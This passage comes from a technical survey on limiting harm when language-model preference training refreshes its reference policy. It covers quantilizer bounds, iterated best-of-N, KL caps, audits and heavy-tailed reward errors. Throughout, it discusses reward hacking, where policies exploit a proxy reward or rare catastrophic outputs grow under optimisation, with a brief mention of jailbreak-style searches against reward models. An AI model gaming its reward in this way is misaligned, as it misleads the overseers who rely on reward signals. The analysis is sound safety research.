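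$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_K}[c]\le q^{-K}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c].$$

In the three-response example at $q=0.1$, repeating the same operation for three rounds raises the exploit's share from 0.1% to 1%, then to 10%, then to 100%. The first round produces an excellent policy, with an average true quality of 0.98, but quality falls to 0.80 after the second round and to $-1$ after the third.

Now suppose that the original base produces a catastrophe once in a million responses. The table shows the highest rate that the bound allows.

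| Rounds | $q=0.5$ | $q=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 125,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 6 | about 1 in 16,000 | certainty |
| 10 | about 1 in 1,000 | certainty |
| 20 | certainty | certainty |

A bound that reaches certainty no longer rules anything out. The model itself will produce catastrophic responses with certainty only if they rank at the very top in every round.

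If the utility changes between rounds, the result is no longer a $q^K$-quantilizer for any one utility. Two rounds at $q=0.1$ with different utilities leave 1% of the base's probability, but not the top 1% by either ranking. The bound survives anyway, because its proof never mentions the utility:

$$\pi_K(y)\le\frac{\pi_{K-1}(y)}{q}\le\cdots\le\frac{\pi_0(y)}{q^K}.$$

Except for responses at a boundary, every response that survives all $K$ rounds is exactly $q^{-K}$ times as likely as it was at the start. Changing the utility changes which responses survive. If the second round's labels correctly rank the exploit last, a 0.1-quantilizer removes it completely. The guarantee does not become tighter as a result, because it has to cover harms that the new labels also miss.

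### Largest log-ratios add

The product of the per-round factors becomes a sum in logarithms. Write

$$D_\infty(\pi\|\pi')=\max_y\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi'(y)}$$

for the largest log density ratio between two policies. For any response, the total log-ratio is the sum of the log-ratios of the individual steps, and no step's log-ratio exceeds that step's maximum. So

$$D_\infty(\pi_K\|\pi_0)\le\sum_{k=1}^{K}D_\infty(\pi_k\|\pi_{k-1}).$$

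KL divergence has no such property, so its steps can look small while the total grows. The next table compares the two measures, in nats, over ten rounds of three procedures. The first row uses the three-response example, and the other two assume a base with very many responses.

| Ten rounds of | Sum of the steps' KL | KL from the start | Sum of the steps' largest log-ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact penalised updates, $\beta=1$ | 0.94 | 6.86 | 6.90 |
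| Best-of-2 selection | 1.93 | 5.93 | 6.93 |
| Quantilizing at $q=0.5$ | 6.93 | 6.93 | 6.93 |

The last column is an upper bound on the total, since a KL divergence can't exceed the largest log-ratio. A developer could therefore set a limit on the total at the start and divide it among the rounds. If the base's catastrophe rate is one in a million and one in a thousand is tolerable, the limit is $\ln 1000$, or 6.9 nats. That allows three rounds at $q=0.1$, or nearly ten with the weaker selection of $q=0.5$.

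The largest log-ratio is hard to measure because it is a maximum over every possible response. Small per-token changes also add up along a response, so a limit of 0.01 nats on each token's log-ratio still allows 5 nats over 500 tokens, which is a probability ratio of about 150.

Sampling gives a weaker version of the bound. Suppose a developer draws $n$ responses from the new policy, computes each one's density ratio relative to the original base, and finds none above $R$. With 95% confidence, the new policy gives at most about $3/n$ of its probability to responses whose ratio exceeds $R$. If the base's catastrophe rate is $p$, the new policy's rate is then at most about $Rp+3/n$. The check requires only the two models' probabilities, not a judgment of what is harmful, so it works for unknown costs. But it needs the original base, and it can't establish rates below $3/n$.

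Preserving the base's support, the set of responses with non-zero probability, gives almost no protection because a language model's support includes almost every response. Even a response with probability $10^{-30}$ could become certain after thirty rounds at $q=0.1$. Staying within the support is still necessary, since Carey's results show that any strategy that takes an action the base never takes has no lower limit on its performance.

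### Best-of-N training with a moving anchor

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, train a model to reproduce best-of-$N$ sampling in a single draw, and their iterative version compounds in this way. They observe that the best of $N$ samples from a best-of-$N$ policy is equivalent to the best of $N^2$ samples from the original, and that $M$ rounds give the best of $N^M$. Their formula for the best-of-$N$ distribution shows that each round multiplies a response's probability by at most $N$. So $M$ exact rounds multiply it by at most $N^M$, just as $K$ quantilizing rounds multiply it by at most $q^{-K}$.

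Sessa and colleagues iterate because a large $N$ makes the target distribution sensitive to errors in estimating how a response ranks, and because drawing from that distribution takes many samples. They fix a small $N$, usually 2, and distil the best-of-$N$ version of an anchor policy that follows the trained model. *Faster WIND* (2024) also describes best-of-$N$ distillation with a reference updated by exponential averaging.

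On a summarization task, runs with a fixed anchor and $N$ of 4, 8 or 16 eventually stopped improving, earlier for smaller $N$. Runs with a moving anchor kept gaining reward and moving away from the starting model. At equal divergence from that model, the two kinds of run scored about the same. In later experiments on Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, the divergence grew steadily throughout training.

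Sessa and colleagues count it as an advantage that the method does not require choosing a regularization strength beforehand. This is a problem for a cost bound, because the number of rounds now determines the effective $N$, and they expect too large an $N$ to cause reward over-optimization. Twenty exact best-of-2 rounds are equivalent to taking the best of about a million samples. If the base rate is one catastrophe in a million samples, the bound no longer limits the probability of catastrophe.

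They conjecture that best-of-$N$ makes reward hacking less likely because it uses only the rank of a response. Its implied reward is the logarithm of that rank, which penalizes bad responses severely and adds little for outstanding ones. This may help when the reward model overstates how good an exploit is, but it can't help when the reward model ranks the exploit first, which is the worst case that the bound has to cover.

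Sessa and colleagues compared an anchor that copied the policy every 50 steps with a slower one that moved 2% of the way towards the policy's weights at each step. The two runs gained reward at the same pace, but the averaged anchor left the 7-billion-parameter model closer to its starting point. Adding a penalty to keep the policy near the moving anchor also slowed the departure, but neither change limits how far the policy can move in total.

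### Auditing each new base

A developer need not rely on the inherited bound. After each round it could test the new policy directly and use the result as a fresh starting point. If $n$ independent samples contain no catastrophe, the true rate $p$ satisfies $(1-p)^n\ge 0.05$ with 95% confidence, which gives $p\le 3/n$ to a good approximation. The next round can raise this by a factor of $1/q$, so the bound on the next policy is

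$$\frac{3}{nq}.$$

This stops the compounding, because the bound no longer depends on the number of rounds. However, the bound can't fall below what the audit could detect. With 10,000 clean samples and $q=0.1$, it stays at 3 in 1,000 for as long as the developer continues, three thousand times the original rate of one in a million. After two rounds from that base, the inherited bound on the current policy is 1 in 10,000, still tighter than the 3 in 10,000 that the audit supports. The audit gives the tighter bound only from the third round.

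Showing again that the rate is at most one in a million takes about 3 million clean samples. If the policy will be the base for a further round at $q=0.1$, and the next policy must also stay within one in a million, the base's rate must be at most one in ten million, which takes about 30 million clean samples to show. Each sample must be judged correctly, and if the judge catches only half of all catastrophes, the bound on the rate doubles. A developer who retrains after every failed audit until one comes back clean loses the 95% confidence, because a policy that is too dangerous will sometimes pass by luck.

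The same arithmetic applies to the original base, so a developer can't assume its one-in-a-million rate either. With a fixed base, though, one large audit covers every later policy. After auditing 3 million samples once, the developer can change the utility as often as new labels arrive, and each 0.1-quantilizer of that base still has a rate of at most 1 in 100,000. But the developer must always select from the original base's samples, which gives up the gradual improvement that made the rounds attractive.

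Audits also reintroduce a limitation that quantilizing was meant to avoid, because they cover only the harms that the judge can see. The bound on a quantilizer covers every non-negative cost, including ones that nobody can recognise.

### Costs that somebody measures

Constrained reinforcement learning makes a different kind of promise about safety during repeated updates. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the agent a separate cost function alongside the reward, with a limit $d$ on the expected total cost. Each update maximises estimated reward while keeping estimated cost under $d$ and the KL divergence from the current policy under $\delta$. If an update exists that meets both conditions, the new policy's cost $J_C$ satisfies

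$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which sets how much later costs count, and $\epsilon_C$ is the new policy's largest expected cost advantage in any situation.

This bound doesn't grow with the number of updates. Each update measures the cost again on samples from the current policy and applies the same limit $d$, so an earlier violation doesn't carry over. The bound on the violation can be very loose, though. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, it is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$. For a single response with no later turns, $\gamma$ is zero and the extra term vanishes, leaving only the error in estimating the cost from samples.

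That remaining error matters most for rare harms. If one response in a million is catastrophic, a batch of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of containing one. In the other 99% or so of batches, the estimated cost is zero and the constraint has no effect on the update. Sampling more responses doesn't help if the cost function leaves out the harm.

*BSO* (2026) applies the same idea to language models. Its optimal safe policy is the reference multiplied by $\exp((r-C\,s)/\beta)$, where $s$ scores how unsafe a response is and $C$ is the weight on that score. When $s$ is accurate, updating the reference makes the policy safer, because each round suppresses unsafe responses again. In the three-response example, $s=1$ for the exploit and $C=3$ would give the exploit a net reward of $-1$, and repeated rounds would converge on the good response. If $s=0$ for the exploit, the formula reduces to the ordinary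 tilt and repeated rounds converge on the exploit, as before.

Trust-region policy optimization also has a guarantee, but only for the reward. Achiam and colleagues show that an update within a KL limit of $\delta$ can lower expected reward by at most $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\epsilon$ is defined like $\epsilon_C$ but for the reward. In preference training that reward is the proxy, so the guarantee does not prevent reward over-optimization.

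### Many decisions in a row

The factors multiply across decisions as they do across rounds. If an agent makes $m$ decisions and quantilizes each one separately, a particular sequence of choices can become $q^{-m}$ times as likely as under the base distribution. MIRI's summary lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

Suppose an agent picks two numbers between 0 and 1, its reward is their sum, and the base distribution is uniform over both. Quantilizing each choice separately at $q=0.1$ restricts both numbers to the range from 0.9 to 1, which has a probability of 1% under the base distribution. Any cost that occurs only in that region becomes 100 times as frequent. Quantilizing the pair as one action restricts their sum to about 1.55 or more and makes any cost at most 10 times as frequent.

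Quantilizing each decision separately is acceptable if the total cost is a sum of terms that each depend on a single decision. Each term then grows by a factor of at most $1/q$, and so does the sum, however many decisions there are. This bound does not hold for a cost that depends on a combination of decisions. Suppose a coding agent makes twenty edits, each at most twice as likely as under its base. If only one exact sequence of twenty edits opens a security hole, that sequence can become $2^{20}$ times as likely, or about a million times. An auditor who checked each edit separately would not find the problem.

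The same assumption gives a neat extension to Markov decision processes, in which each action moves the agent between states. Let $Z_\pi(s)$ be the share of its time, discounted for the future, that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, and let $\sigma$ be the trusted base policy. Assume that the unknown cost is a non-negative penalty attached to each state, that it averages at most 1 under $\sigma$, and that it adds up over time. The worst possible penalty then falls entirely on the state whose share has grown most, so the best guaranteed result comes from maximising

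$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim Z_\pi}[R(s)]-\eta\,\max_s\frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_\sigma(s)},$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\eta$ sets how much hidden cost matters. A policy that does this is a quantilal policy. With geometric discounting, one always exists that depends only on the current state, and an algorithm can find it in polynomial time. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to choose at random.

A quantilal policy avoids the factor of $q^{-m}$ because it limits how often the agent visits each state relative to the base policy, not how likely each path is. If the state records only the latest edit, a penalty on states cannot represent a harmful combination of edits such as the security hole. Recording every edit so far fixes this, but the limit on the state ratio then constrains the whole sequence, so the agent can improve on the base much less. Making each quantilal policy the base for the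 next round multiplies the state ratios, just as it does for single responses.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies quantilizing agents whose observed reward may be false. Carey describes its setting as ergodic, which roughly means that no action traps the agent permanently, so the analysis excludes permanent disasters. The paper leaves open how an agent could adapt its own threshold as it gains experience.

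### How much trust the original base deserves

Defenders of a moving base can answer that the starting checkpoint was never fully trusted either. The quantilizer's bound depends on how safely the base behaves, which is only partly known for a language model. The main result of *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) is that many kinds of decision rule tend, for most of the goals they might have, to choose whichever set of outcomes offers more options. This result covers quantilizers with a uniform base distribution as well as maximisers, so a quantilizer's safety depends on having a base that rarely does dangerous things.

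A starting checkpoint may also have been optimized already. Sessa and colleagues used their moving-anchor method to train Gemma 1.1, which Xiong and colleagues later used as the starting point for their mathematics agents. Calling such a model $\pi_0$ only means that the record of its training starts there, and is no reason to trust the model more.

This objection weakens the case for any particular base but doesn't change the arithmetic. If the base's catastrophe rate is one in a thousand instead of one in a million, the bound reaches 1 after three rounds at $q=0.1$ instead of six, which is a reason to select less aggressively when the base is unreliable.

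Even a base distribution of ordinary human actions can have a high expected harm. Suppose half of these actions eventually do 100 units of good and half do 100 units of harm. The average effect is zero, but the expected harm, ignoring the good, is 50. A 0.1-quantilizer's bound then allows an expected harm of up to 500, although no action does more than 100, and no bound guarantees that the matching benefits are preserved. MIRI also mentions this weakness.

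Another reply is that worst-case bounds are far too pessimistic. The factor $q^{-K}$ assumes that catastrophic responses rank near the top in every round. If harm is unrelated to the ranking, selection leaves its rate unchanged, and after six rounds it is still one in a million. This is right about typical cases, but errors in a reward model are correlated with the ranking, because overestimating a response's reward raises its rank. How loose the bound is therefore depends on how often harmful responses are also overrated.

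Carey's experiments show that a fixed base is useful, but also that the theory predicts little of the detail. He used three simulated tasks in which the stated reward can be exploited. One rewards a hopping robot for leaning forward, so an optimizer learns to fall over. He trained quantilizers by imitating only the highest-scoring demonstrations, with $q$ from 0.5 down to 0.01, and compared them with full imitation and with reinforcement learning on the stated reward. Reinforcement learning exploited the reward in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better.

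The 0.01-quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including a pinball game that was the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee. The number of demonstrations may explain some of this, since the top 1% contains about 38 episodes for the robot but only 9 and 4 for the others. Each quantilizer also selected only once, so the experiments didn't test what happens when the base distribution changes between rounds.

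The last reply is that a later policy may be the safer base. Safety training can lower the rate of harmful answers, as it did on the cost model in Wang and colleagues' first experiment, and a developer would then be wrong to keep returning to the more harmful starting point. This is a good argument for harms that the training measured, since an audit can confirm the improvement. For harms that it didn't measure, the only available bound on the later policy is still the one inherited from the original base, multiplied by the factor accumulated since. A developer could reasonably move the base once, after a careful audit, and accept a single factor of $1/q$ on unmeasured harms. Moving it every round, based on the same reward used in training, multiplies the bound by $1/q$ each time without any new evidence that the base can be trusted.

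## Capping total divergence from the starting checkpoint

A developer can also let the reference move while limiting the model's total divergence from the starting checkpoint $\pi_0$. Each update still stays near a recent policy, but the developer also tracks $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$. When it reaches a cap, the developer can stop training, add a penalty towards $\pi_0$, or return to the last saved model that was under the cap.

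If training is exact, a cap on total divergence is equivalent to a penalty of some strength, as with the step limits in trust-region methods. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) proves this for a narrower constraint on the mix of perspectives in a model's answers, showing that for every cap that binds, some penalty strength gives the same best policy. The argument carries over to whole responses. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) derives the same exponential tilt by minimising KL subject to a floor on the reward. In the three-response example, a cap of 1 nat corresponds to a tilt of 2.66. The exploit then has a probability of 8%, and average true quality is 0.48, close to the best that any tilt achieves.

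The formulations respond differently to changes such as a new reward scale. If the next round's reward model spreads its scores twice as widely, the same $\beta$ produces twice the tilt, and a reward floor set on the old scale no longer applies. A cap on divergence from $\pi_0$, measured in nats, keeps the same meaning in every round because it doesn't depend on the reward scale.

### Measuring the drift

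The measurement uses the same log-ratio as the ordinary penalty, with the stored $\pi_0$ in place of the moving reference. The developer samples one response $y_i$ from the current policy for each of $n$ prompts, scores it under both models, and averages:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\log\pi(y_i|x_i)-\log\pi_0(y_i|x_i)\big].$$

The samples must come from the current policy, because responses from the preference dataset or from $\pi_0$ may miss the outputs that matter, which are the new ones the model has learned to produce.

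Scoring a finished response with $\pi_0$ takes little compute because it needs only one pass and no gradients, whereas generating a response takes a pass for every token. If the training method already samples from the current policy, the only extra requirements are storing $\pi_0$ and running the scoring passes. DPO on a fixed dataset produces no samples, so the developer must also generate them.

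Total divergence depends heavily on response length because per-token differences add up. A cap therefore needs to specify whether it applies per token or per response, and published values often leave this unclear. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) sets a target of 0.5, and its formula compares that target with the divergence at a single token. Taken literally, the formula permits 10 nats over a 20-token reply. A per-response cap instead constrains long answers more tightly per token, which encourages short ones.

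An average can also hide large drift on a few prompts. If 99 prompts in 100 show no drift and the last shows 100 nats, the average is 1 nat. A developer who draws several samples per prompt can report the worst few per cent of prompts next to the mean. Rare outputs are harder to catch. If 1% of responses are a strange string with a log-ratio of 1,000 nats, that string adds 10 nats to the true divergence, but a batch of 100 samples has a 37% chance of missing it and showing almost no drift.

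This direction of the KL barely penalizes lost variety. A policy that drops half of $\pi_0$'s probability mass and keeps the other half in proportion has a divergence of only $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* raises the same problem, that a policy can concentrate on a few high-reward responses and still count as close to its reference.

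In an online discussion of their paper, Gao and colleagues said they used KL mostly because earlier work had used it to measure the amount of optimisation. They added that it puts a hard limit on how much a model's outputs can change. The limit holds only on average, which matters for rare events.

### Dividing a cap between rounds

Tilts add across rounds, so the easiest approach is to divide the total tilt among them. A single run at $\beta=0.1$ has a tilt of 10. To match it over five rounds that each refresh the reference, each round gets a tilt of 2, so $\beta=0.5$. Leaving $\beta$ at 0.1 in all five rounds would give a total tilt of 50, or an effective $\beta$ of 0.02.

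The rounds don't need equal shares of the tilt. β values of 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25 also give a total tilt of 10, and they save most of the movement for later rounds, when the labels compare responses the model now writes. If the developer expects labels to get worse as the model's responses become less familiar, the larger shares should come first.

Dividing the total KL among the rounds does not work, because the KLs of successive steps do not add up to the total. The table shows five equal rounds in the three-response example, with $\beta$ set to about 1.88 so that training ends at a total KL of exactly 1 nat.

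| Round | KL of this step | KL from $\pi_0$ | Exploit's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.02 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 0.026 | 0.09 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 0.035 | 0.26 | 1.7% |
| 4 | 0.044 | 0.56 | 3.9% |
| 5 | 0.050 | 1.00 | 8.1% |

The steps sum to 0.17 nats. If a developer instead allowed 0.2 nats per round, expecting five rounds to total 1 nat, the model would finish 5.4 nats from the starting checkpoint, with the exploit at 79%.

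Total divergence also grows faster with each round. For small tilts it grows with the square of the tilt, so the first of five equal rounds uses a few per cent of the cap and the last uses almost half. A linear extrapolation from an early measurement would badly underestimate the final divergence, and one check per round is too few near the cap.

A learner can avoid the division by updating its reward estimate and keeping its reference fixed. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analyse such a learner in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, on a bandit problem, which is a repeated choice among $K$ options with noisy rewards between 0 and 1. After every observation, the learner recomputes its policy from the reference as $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(\eta\hat r)$, where $\hat r$ is the latest reward estimate plus a bonus for rarely tried options. As data arrives, the tilt stays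 at $\eta$ and the divergence from the reference never exceeds $\eta$ nats.

Ji and colleagues measure the learner's regret, its total shortfall from the best policy for the penalised objective. Over $T$ rounds, regret grows only as $\eta K\log^2 T$ when the penalty is strong, and roughly as $\sqrt{KT}$ when it is weak, the same rate as without a penalty. Their theory covers a finite list of options that the learner can try one by one, which is far from the setting of a language model, but it shows that learning from fresh feedback does not in itself require a moving reference.

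### Schedules, adaptive penalties and hard stops

A fixed schedule of $\beta$ values is the simplest way to respect a cap, but the least reliable. The schedule sets how strongly each round tilts the policy toward the reward, but the resulting divergence also depends on the reward's scale, the length of each round, and chance. Ziegler and colleagues found that identical settings gave different divergences. The divergence should therefore be measured to check that the schedule keeps it under the cap.

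An adaptive penalty reacts to the measurement. Moskovitz and colleagues write out the rule behind Ziegler and colleagues' adjustable $\beta$:

$$e=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}-\theta}{\theta},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \alpha\leftarrow\alpha\,(1+\eta_{\text{KL}}\,e).$$

Here $\theta$ is the target divergence from $\pi_0$, $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty, and $\eta_{\text{KL}}$ sets how fast $\alpha$ adapts. $\alpha$ behaves like a Lagrange multiplier, a weight adjusted to enforce a constraint. With $\eta_{\text{KL}}=1$, it can rise by at most 20% per update, so if it starts ten times too low, it needs at least 13 updates to reach the right level, and the policy can overshoot $\theta$ before then.

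The rule also treats $\theta$ as a target to reach. When the divergence is below $\theta$, the penalty weakens, which pushes the policy toward $\theta$ even if the gains stopped earlier. To make $\theta$ a cap, the developer would set a minimum penalty, or keep a modest fixed penalty and let the adaptive part only add to it. *ARES* (2025), a training method for reasoning models that take images as well as text, treats the KL as a limit in this way and adjusts the penalty weight using a moving average of the measured divergence. The averaging smooths out noise but makes the penalty slower to react.

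Tight caps limit drift but sacrifice some reward. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) reports that in early-stage runs with a KL constraint of 0.1, drift stayed bounded for every method compared, reward was steadier, and gains were smaller. The differences between the methods shrank but did not disappear.

A hard stop needs no tuning beyond the cap. The developer measures divergence from the starting checkpoint at every checkpoint. When it exceeds the cap, the developer returns to the previous checkpoint and either ends training or continues with a stronger penalty. Stopping early without a good signal is less reliable. Zhu and colleagues reported poor text rendering for DiffusionNFT even though they used an early checkpoint, where reward hacking was less severe.

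*The Perfect Blend* argues that a uniform stopping point is impractical when training covers many tasks, since each reward model has its own flaws. Separate caps for, say, coding and medical prompts would help and require no extra measurement. *InfoRM* (2024) uses a different signal for when to stop, computed from the reward model's internal representation of the responses.

Moskovitz and colleagues instead made the KL the objective to minimise. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, with one reward for overlap with the real reply and another for matching its intent, such as asking a question. In runs without a KL penalty, quality rose and then fell as either reward increased, and also as the divergence from $\pi_0$ increased. They call the reward value at which quality peaked the proxy point. Their best method kept the model as close to $\pi_0$ as possible while holding both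 rewards exactly at their proxy points.

The method beat ordinary PPO with a KL target of 0.5 when each had ten preliminary tuning runs, and it held up better when training ran three times as long. Raising or lowering its thresholds by 10% gave worse results. This suggests that knowing where each reward stops being informative helps more than a KL target alone.

Still, the model is small, and the researchers measured quality as the average of six automatic text metrics, chosen because they showed over-optimization. Finding the thresholds also requires some access to true quality, and the developer would have to find them again if each round used a new reward model.

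The learned multipliers can also be unstable. In one variant, which maximised both rewards under ceilings, they oscillated, and the variant did worse than the others. As in the preference games, theory guarantees convergence only for the average of the policies over training. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses convergence of the final policy for objectives that combine several reward constraints with a KL penalty towards the reference. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplemented the 2023 method as a baseline with a single learned reward model, again minimising the KL.

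### What a KL cap guarantees

A cap on total KL limits how common any event can become, including harms that nobody thought to test for. Let $A$ be a set of bad responses, with probability $p_0$ under $\pi_0$ and $p$ under the trained policy. Sorting responses into just two groups, inside $A$ and outside it, can only lower the KL divergence, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)\;\ge\;p\ln\frac{p}{p_0}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}\;\ge\;p\ln\frac{1}{p_0}-\ln 2.$$

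The second step uses two facts: $-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$ is never more than $\ln 2$, and $-\ln(1-p_0)$ is never negative. Rearranging gives

$$p\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)+\ln 2}{\ln(1/p_0)}.$$

For a one-in-a-million event and a cap of 1 nat, the bound is $1.69/13.8$, or about 12%. The bound doesn't depend on the number of rounds, so a model trained with a hundred reference updates has the same guarantee as one trained with none, if both end at the same divergence from $\pi_0$.

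The guarantee is weak, however. For an event with a base probability of one in a million, the table compares it with a cap of the same size on the largest log density ratio, the kind of limit the quantilizer's bound relies on.

| Cap (nats) | KL cap: simple bound | KL cap: true worst case | Density-ratio cap: worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.7% | 1.2% | 1.1 in a million |
| 1 | 12.3% | 9.5% | 2.7 in a million |
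| 5 | 41% | 41% | 148 in a million |
| 10 | 77% | 76% | 2.2% |

The third column gives the exact solution to the two-group inequality, and some policy attains it. At 1 nat, that policy behaves almost like $\pi_0$ about 90% of the time and produces the event the rest of the time. Each response containing the event has a log-ratio of 11.5, but the KL averages it with the log-ratios of the ordinary responses. Keeping the event below one in a thousand would require a KL cap of 0.006 nats, which leaves the model nearly unchanged. A cap on each response's log-ratio could be as high as 6.9 for the same limit.

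The KL cap also does worse on usefulness in the three-response example. At 2.3 nats, the best policy under the cap gives the exploit 26% probability and reaches a true quality of 0.35. The 0.1-quantilizer, whose largest log-ratio is also 2.3, gives the exploit 1% and reaches 0.98. The KL cap's advantage is that a developer can estimate the KL divergence from samples.

If the developer caps the average divergence over prompts, the bound limits only the event's average frequency. An average of 1 nat still allows the model to produce a one-in-a-million event every time on about 7% of prompts. Total divergence grows with response length, and once it exceeds 13.8 nats per response, the bound no longer limits how often an event this rare occurs.

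### When the reward's errors have heavy tails

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) states that the KL term alone has proven inadequate to prevent reward hacking. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show why even a tiny cap might fail. They split the proxy reward into true utility plus an error, and ask how large the error can get under $\pi_0$. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under $\pi_0$, then for any target average reward and any KL cap above zero, some policy reaches the target within the cap.

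The construction moves a probability of $c/t$ onto responses that score above $t$. The average reward then rises by about $c$, and the cost is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{1}{\Pr_{\pi_0}(\text{reward}>t)}.$$

Suppose the chance of a score above $t$ falls as $1/t^3$. With $c=10$ and $t$ at one million, the policy changes one response in 100,000 and gains at least 10 points of reward with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the chance falls as $e^{-t}$ instead, the logarithm equals $t$ and cancels the $1/t$, so gaining 10 points requires about 10 nats however the developer arranges it.

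In the heavy-tailed case the policy is almost identical to $\pi_0$, so the main failure is that true utility does not improve even though the proxy reward rises sharply. The rare-event bound still limits how often the strange responses appear.

Kwa and colleagues also worry about finite caps. If training holds the KL at a fixed value, a policy can raise its reward by making its rare hacks more extreme and offsetting the added KL by giving up some genuine quality. They think true utility is likely to end up near that of $\pi_0$, but they argue this from a toy model and do not prove it.

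Several replies weaken the objection. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, and used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences generated by a chat model. The scores were roughly normally distributed, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random text. They then searched for high-scoring strings with a method used to find jailbreaks. The best string scored 2.24 against an average of 0.33, and its log-probability was about $-1{,}340$. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would diverge from the starting checkpoint by about 13 nats and raise its average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, so a heavy tail could still exist among the rest.

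A developer can also remove the tail by bounding the reward. Win rates, which the Nash methods use, lie between 0 and 1, and for any reward in that range a policy can raise its expected reward by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. At a KL of 0.02 nats, the limit is 0.1. Bounding is a drawback when the real stakes are heavy-tailed, because a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would be penalized no more for a huge loss than for one at the clipping threshold.

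The theorem also shows only that such policies exist. In the example above, the winning responses have a probability of $10^{-18}$ under $\pi_0$, so a training run would never sample one. Refreshing the reference weakens this argument a little, because each round samples from a policy that has already moved towards high scores.

Light-tailed errors do not guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises true utility without limit when errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, but they concede that real errors seem to violate independence. In one of their counterexamples, only responses of middling quality have errors, so selecting for a high score picks middling responses with large errors, and true quality returns to average. They conclude that the KL penalty cannot by itself explain why preference training has worked as well as it has.

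### When the base is only an imitation

The rare-event bound takes $p_0$ from the starting checkpoint. But the checkpoint only approximates how trustworthy people would behave, and it may be far more likely to take a bad action than they would be. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) bases its objection on this difference. The paper considers a Bayesian imitator, which weights many hypotheses about the demonstrator by how well they fit the data and predicts with the weighted mixture.

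Suppose that one hypothesis $\nu_i$ describes some simple bad behaviour and has weight $w_i$. The imitator gives every sequence of actions at least $w_i$ times the probability that $\nu_i$ gives it. So a policy that follows $\nu_i$ exactly has

$$\mathrm{KL}(\nu_i\|\text{imitator})\le\ln\frac{1}{w_i},$$

no matter how many actions it takes. A weight of one in a thousand costs 6.9 nats once, for ten tokens or for ten thousand. After the first few bad actions the imitator comes to expect more of them, and they stop adding to the bill. Simple hypotheses start with more weight, and in a situation unlike anything in the training data the imitator has little evidence against them. The real demonstrator might never have done any such thing.

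A small cap still limits how often the policy can do this. At 1 nat, a behaviour with a weight of one in a thousand can take up at most about 22% of responses. That limit is not reassuring if the behaviour is seriously harmful, and nobody knows the weights. Refreshing the reference without a total cap would be worse, since the behaviour would already be common in the next reference and the policy could adopt it fully with little further divergence.

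The paper proposes replacing the base with a pessimistic imitator, which Cohen and colleagues described in 2022. This imitator gives an action a high probability only if all the sufficiently plausible hypotheses do. If the plausibility threshold is low enough, a KL penalty towards this imitator is at least as strong as one towards the trusted demonstrator. The paper summarises the change as moving from "Don't do anything I would never do", as far as the imitator knows, to "Don't do anything I might never do".

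The drawback is that the imitator's probabilities can sum to less than one. Where the hypotheses disagree, it may give every action a probability near zero. Every policy is then very far from the imitator, and the agent has to ask a person for help. Nobody has a list of hypotheses to be pessimistic over for a language model, so a developer who caps drift from an ordinary checkpoint still relies on how that checkpoint extrapolates to situations its training data didn't cover.

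## Does distance from the starting checkpoint predict harm?

Capping divergence from $\pi_0$ gives up some reward, which is worthwhile only if distance from $\pi_0$ is related to harm. Developers who refresh the reference doubt that it is. Gorbatovski and colleagues write that moving away from the supervised model is "not inherently bad" and is beneficial if the metrics improve. Those who cap the distance or keep a fixed reference answer that metrics cover only what somebody thought to measure, so a drifting model can lose anything else without anyone noticing.

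Harm here can mean worse answers, weaker safety behaviour (such as refusing fewer dangerous requests), or a rare catastrophe. There is good evidence about worse answers, little about safety behaviour, and a theorem but no measurements about rare catastrophes.

### Quality rises with distance, then falls

Because true quality is expensive to measure, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as a stand-in. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. Then they optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

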